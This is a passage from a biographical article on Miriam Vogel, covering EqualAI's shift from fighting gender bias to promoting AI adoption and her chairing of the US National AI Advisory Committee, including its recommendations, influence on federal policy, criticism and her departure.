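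EqualAI's 2026 playbook credits Vogel with "a profound impact within Fortune 100 companies". The most specific support comes from an interview she gave around March 2026, Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI’s President & CEO Miriam Vogel*. Asked for a real example, she described an unnamed company that had assigned an owner to each AI system and set rules for escalating problems before it deployed AI widely. She said that when a competitor had a serious incident, the company could answer its board, investors and regulators quickly. Good records could plausibly have that benefit, but outsiders cannot check the story, and it doesn't show whether the company's AI treated people fairly.

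### From gender bias to adoption

EqualAI's stated purpose has changed a great deal during Vogel's time there.

| When | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Eradicate gender bias in the engineering of AI | LivePerson |
| August 2020 | Reduce unconscious bias in the development and use of AI | EqualAI |
| 2022 tax filing | Expand the availability of safe and responsible AI, and reduce bias | Intellispect |
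| 2024 tax filing | Promote the common interest of companies that create or use AI, through awareness and alignment on governance | Siviq |
| January 2025 | Help organisations define AI governance that fosters innovation and responsible adoption | EqualAI |
| January 2026 | Governance that drives innovation and broader adoption, and AI understanding for all Americans | EqualAI |

Vogel explained part of the change in Axios' *How fear of AI could limit its benefits to a few* (2024). She said EqualAI had always been "AI net positive" but began by warning enthusiasts about the hazards. After generative AI arrived, she became more concerned about people who were too frightened to use it. If they stayed away, AI might benefit only "a small, homogenous group". Her remedy was AI literacy, which she defined as critical thinking and not just computer science.

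This keeps some of the original concern with fairness, since people who never use a technology cannot share in its benefits or influence its design. But it is a different problem from the one EqualAI started with, because teaching a job applicant to use a chatbot does not stop a hiring tool from wrongly rejecting her.

Vogel described the shift to the new language in July 2024, before the election, so President Trump's return to office and his administration's hostility to diversity programmes cannot have been its original cause. They may still have encouraged EqualAI to drop the word "bias" from its description of itself. Its members may also have encouraged the change, because "adoption" and "innovation" are more attractive goals to them than correcting their own systems. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

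In January 2025 EqualAI began an AI literacy initiative, partly funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It planned an online library of teaching materials, more workshops and a podcast series that Vogel would host with Rosalind Wiseman, an author on education and youth culture. The board playbook followed a year later, with contributions from partners at the law firm WilmerHale. It covers inventories, risk levels, board committees and staff training, and mentions potential bias among the limitations companies should disclose when they market AI. Vogel told Partnership on AI that more playbooks were coming and predicted that companies would come to treat governance as "competitive infrastructure".

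## Chairing the National AI Advisory Committee

Vogel chaired NAIAC for about three years from April 2022 while running EqualAI. The unpaid post brought her closer to national AI policy than any of her earlier jobs, but it gave her almost no formal power.

### A committee that can only advise

Congress created the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists 13 subjects for it to advise on. They include US competitiveness, the workforce, legal rights and the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence" (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). The Commerce Secretary appoints the members, and NIST, the Commerce agency that wrote the government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework,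 provides the staff.

The act required a first report by the start of 2022. The Commerce Department set up the committee only in late 2021, according to Nextgov/FCW's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board*, and the deadline passed before the committee had any members. The first report was 16 months late, but Vogel can hardly be blamed for the delay because she became chair after the deadline.

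The chair has little formal authority. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), a NIST employee known as the designated federal officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. The chair is consulted on when to meet but cannot choose or dismiss members. She also cannot issue advice alone, because the committee acts only when at least half of the members without a conflict of interest are present. The president can ignore the committee's recommendations. The chair's influence therefore depends mostly on leading the discussion and getting members to agree.

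The charter also requires members to add a disclaimer if they mention the committee when speaking for themselves. When Vogel and some colleagues discussed their draft report at a think-tank event in April 2023, the moderator introduced them as experts who were not speaking for NAIAC, according to the Brookings transcript (2023). Her interviews from these years are likewise evidence of her own views, not the committee's.

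### The members and the law enforcement subcommittee

The department announced the first 27 members on 14 April 2022, in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Vogel was chair and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, was vice chair. All were to serve three-year terms. The department did not explain the choice of chair in the announcement, but Vogel had twice coordinated groups of agencies that kept their own powers. That experience was reasonable preparation for leading a committee that had no powers of its own.

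At the first meeting, on 4 May 2022, Vogel formally established a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. This is the only task the act requires of the chair by title. Vogel and Manyika wrote a year later that the subcommittee's membership had only recently been approved, and it did not begin work until August 2023, 15 months after she established it.

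Its ten members included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, and executives from the data company Palantir and the facial recognition company Rank One Computing. In February 2024 they proposed narrowing two exceptions that let federal agencies leave AI tools out of their public inventories, one for sensitive law enforcement uses and one for common commercial products. They also wanted agencies to publish policies for using high-risk AI. A September 2024 recommendation concerned field tests of police AI tools, a kind of evidence that the Justice Department's bias training lacked.

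The main committee had shrunk to 23 members by May 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reported that the department added four members that September: Aneesh Chopra, the first US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel office; Christopher Howard of Arizona State University; and Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward.

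### How it worked and what it recommended

In the first year, members formed five working groups, with each person serving on two, and held three public meetings. The groups drafted proposals for the whole committee to approve. After the release of ChatGPT and its rivals made AI a national issue, the committee reorganised its groups and met in public almost every month. By May 2024 it had heard more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions and issued 18 recommendation papers, according to a summary by NAIAC (2024).

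The committee then made recommendations more slowly. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work to January 2025, lists only one more, the one on field tests.

The first-year report by NAIAC (2023) has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions, most of them about how the government organises itself. The committee asked the White House to appoint a director for its National AI Initiative Office, a post vacant since August 2022, and to give the office at least six full-time staff. It wanted at least three agencies to try NIST's risk framework and report back within a year. Other proposals would have given academic researchers access to large-scale computing, made it easier for foreign AI specialists to stay in the country, and increased funding for NIST.

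One proposal, which was close to Vogel's earlier work, was to provide more resources for enforcing civil rights law where AI is involved. The part of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division that focused on AI had one attorney in fiscal 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023), though Congress had since funded 16 attorney positions.

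The second-year papers were narrower. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) summarises their proposals, which include a national AI literacy campaign, better federal purchasing of AI, and a pilot system for developers and users to report harm from AI after its release. The reporting system was among the more useful ideas, because it would have given regulators a record of actual failures.

### Existential risk

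The committee said little about whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), its main text on the subject, has just two sentences of substance. They say that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out attention to AI's benefits.

The committee took a position on priorities without denying the risk or estimating how likely it was. A president reading the statement would have learned what not to neglect, but not how seriously to take the danger. Two months earlier, the committee had heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned of such a disaster.

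Other papers went somewhat further. In the same month as the statement, the committee published findings on future risks that covered malicious use, systems that get around safety measures, and "catastrophic risks like destabilization of democracy". It also proposed a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to monitor risks. In March 2024 it held two panels on AI safety, and in May it published its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on the subject.

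No title in NIST's archive mentions artificial general intelligence, although Congress had asked the committee for advice on progress towards it. Given how fast AI has advanced since, that looks like the most serious gap in the committee's work under Vogel.

### Did the White House follow its advice?

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the first-year report. The committee has since said that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The committee's best example is the chief AI officer, an official responsible for an agency's use of AI.

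Vogel told Pondering AI that "more robust leadership across the federal agencies" had been one of the committee's recommendations, and that she was very pleased with the result. Her account matches the 2023 report, which called for "senior agency leadership (e.g., a Chief AI Officer)" and said an agency could either give the job to its existing technology or information chief or appoint a new chief AI officer. The committee's second-year report is less precise. It states that NAIAC had "proposed the creation of Chief AI Officer roles", although that was only one of the options.

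The committee suggested an executive order, followed by a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, on how to choose and empower chief AI officers. Events fit this advice well. Biden's order required each agency to designate an officer, and OMB issued its memo on 28 March 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but OMB's replacement memo that April kept the posts.

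None of this proves that the committee caused the change. Some agencies already had such officers in 2023, as its report acknowledged, and an order followed by an OMB memo is a normal way to run the executive branch. The committee modelled the idea on an earlier law that had required agencies to name chief data officers, and relied on research co-written by one of its members, Daniel Ho of Stanford. Even within the committee, then, the idea probably owed more to Ho than to Vogel.

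The committee's other examples vary in how closely they match.

| Committee's proposal, May 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| A senior AI official in each agency, possibly a chief AI officer | A chief AI officer in each agency |
| A council on all emerging technology, perhaps led by the vice president | A White House council on AI only |
| A trial of NIST's risk framework in at least three agencies | Adoption by a range of agencies, by the committee's account |
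| A national AI research resource, following an earlier task force's plan | A pilot of the resource, citing that task force |
| One chief responsible AI officer for the whole government | No such post |

The order credits the earlier task force, rather than the committee, for the research resource. The committee also counted its December 2023 recommendation for an AI Safety Institute at NIST as "now implemented", but the administration had already announced the institute on 1 November.

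The committee plausibly influenced the introduction of chief AI officers, but its influence on most of the other measures has only been claimed. It probably helped by giving officials detailed versions of ideas that were already circulating, with the backing of companies, academics and a trade union federation. Vogel can take some credit for getting such a mixed group to agree on 24 actions within a year.

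### Her views on federal policy

In the same 2024 interview, Vogel called herself "AI net positive". She was excited about AI's potential to spread opportunity, provided people checked that it was not "scaling harms and discrimination". She called Biden's order the most sweeping in history, with some 150 assignments for more than 50 government bodies, but also "a starting point".

Vogel thought regulation had an undeserved bad reputation. She said it could be "onerous" or "overbearing", but it was a tool that at its best built trust and encouraged innovation. People board aircraft because they believe common standards keep them safe. She expected rules for AI to vary by use, much as speed limits vary by place. Drivers still know that each place has a limit.

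The comparison with aircraft would justify stronger rules than those she praised. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas Biden's order mostly gave tasks to federal agencies. She did not tell Pondering AI which uses of AI, if any, should need advance approval.

Vogel also argued that officials need AI literacy. A procurement officer, for example, may be buying a system that contains AI without knowing it. The officer has to know what to ask the seller, recognise an unclear answer and ask a follow-up question. If the officer then raises a concern, a supervisor has to understand why it matters, or nothing will happen.

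She said Congress had improved, recalling that "a few years ago" a member at a hearing had asked her about "A1". The remark indicates that she has appeared before Congress at least once, probably before she became chair. No testimony from her time as chair has turned up.

### Criticism

Conservative criticism focused on her support for regulation. *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For 'Inclusivity'*, a 2023 Daily Caller News Foundation article carried by Conservative Daily News, quoted an interview in which Vogel said AI could bring more jobs, education and "inclusivity", and that government and civil society should "mandate what the expectations are". It also noted that the White House had consulted EqualAI on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. EqualAI, NAIAC and the White House science office did not respond to the outlet.

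The headline is loaded but has some basis, since Vogel did connect the two ideas. She also said in that interview that industry had to play a role alongside regulation. The article contains no argument that her proposals would do harm, so it is more useful as a record of what some conservatives disliked than as a case against her.

Four of the committee's 26 members at the time thought its first report did not go far enough. Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale objected in a joint statement in the report, which Haven's research institute, Data & Society, republished as *Member Perspective*. They wanted the committee to build its work on the Blueprint and to put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns". They called for a federal privacy law, protection for workers managed by algorithms, an immediate start for the law enforcement subcommittee, and far more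 public debate. An outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had already pressed Vogel on public participation, according to a letter from CAIDP (2023).

The committee partly addressed the four members' concerns. In June 2023 it held four sessions with civil rights groups, technology organisations and trade unions, and that autumn it issued advice on using NIST's framework in a "rights-respecting" way. Haven and Ballantyne each later co-chaired a working group. The committee's main second-year recommendations did not include the four members' call for Congress to legislate on privacy. The second-year report lists their statement among the advice that the White House had acted on, although they had written it because they thought the committee's own advice fell short.

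Corporate representation was a structural problem for the committee. Of the 27 original members, 12 worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Anthropic, and another led a software trade association. Congress had asked for members from companies, and a committee without them would have known less about the technology. But many of the committee's recommendations, such as voluntary risk assessments and more money for NIST, would have cost those companies very little. The committee may have favored such measures as much because of its remit as its membership, since a president has more control over agencies than over private firms.

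Vogel had closer ties to some members. In August 2022 two of them, Susan Gonzales and Reggie Townsend, also belonged to EqualAI's leadership, according to LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022). EqualAI was also taking money from SAS, Townsend's employer. The committee's charter requires members appointed for their own expertise to follow federal conflict-of-interest law and file financial disclosures. There is no public sign that anyone broke these rules, but outsiders cannot easily check because the disclosures are confidential.

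### The Trump report and her departure

The committee's last known work under Vogel was a report for the new Trump administration. Members approved a draft with ten priorities on 28 January 2025, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. Vogel commended the administration for its early commitment to AI and called the recommendations "the start of a dialog". NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee DRAFT Agenda* (2025) allotted 50 minutes to deliberate and vote, so members must have settled most of the content beforehand.

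The draft by NAIAC (2025) kept several older proposals, including more funding for the AI Safety Institute, but presented them differently. In 2023 the committee had wanted to model its literacy campaign on Biden's "digital equity" work. Now it justified the campaign by arguing that ignorance and fear of AI were holding back adoption, which was also EqualAI's new message that month. Tailoring advice to a new president is sensible, but the draft flattered Trump by wrongly stating that he had signed the committee's founding act on 20 December 2019. The act became law more than a year later, when Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill that contained it.

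Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025) reported that the final recommendations would go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House. Neither a published final version nor a response from Trump has been found.

Vogel probably left in spring 2025. The January agenda is the latest official document that names her as chair, and the original members' three-year terms were due to end around April. Later that year, a DC Bar speaker biography listed her as a former chair. Some pages, such as an undated one at Global Data Innovation, still list her as chair but are most likely out of date. There is no known announcement of her departure, and nothing suggests that she was dismissed.

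There is no sign of a successor to Vogel. Under the charter, the vice chair fills in until the Commerce Secretary appoints a new chair, but Manyika's term as vice chair was due to end at the same time as Vogel's. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated on 22 July 2026, named no chair and listed no upcoming meeting. NIST was still inviting nominations and would provide the list of members only on request. It said members might be asked for advice on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan.

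The committee still exists in law. The Commerce Department ended 14 of its other advisory committees in February 2025, but its *Federal Advisory Committees* page lists NAIAC without marking it as terminated. The department could choose whether to keep those 14, but Congress required NAIAC and exempted it from the usual expiry rule. The committee's current charter runs until September 2028 and calls for at least two meetings a year, which it does not appear to be holding.
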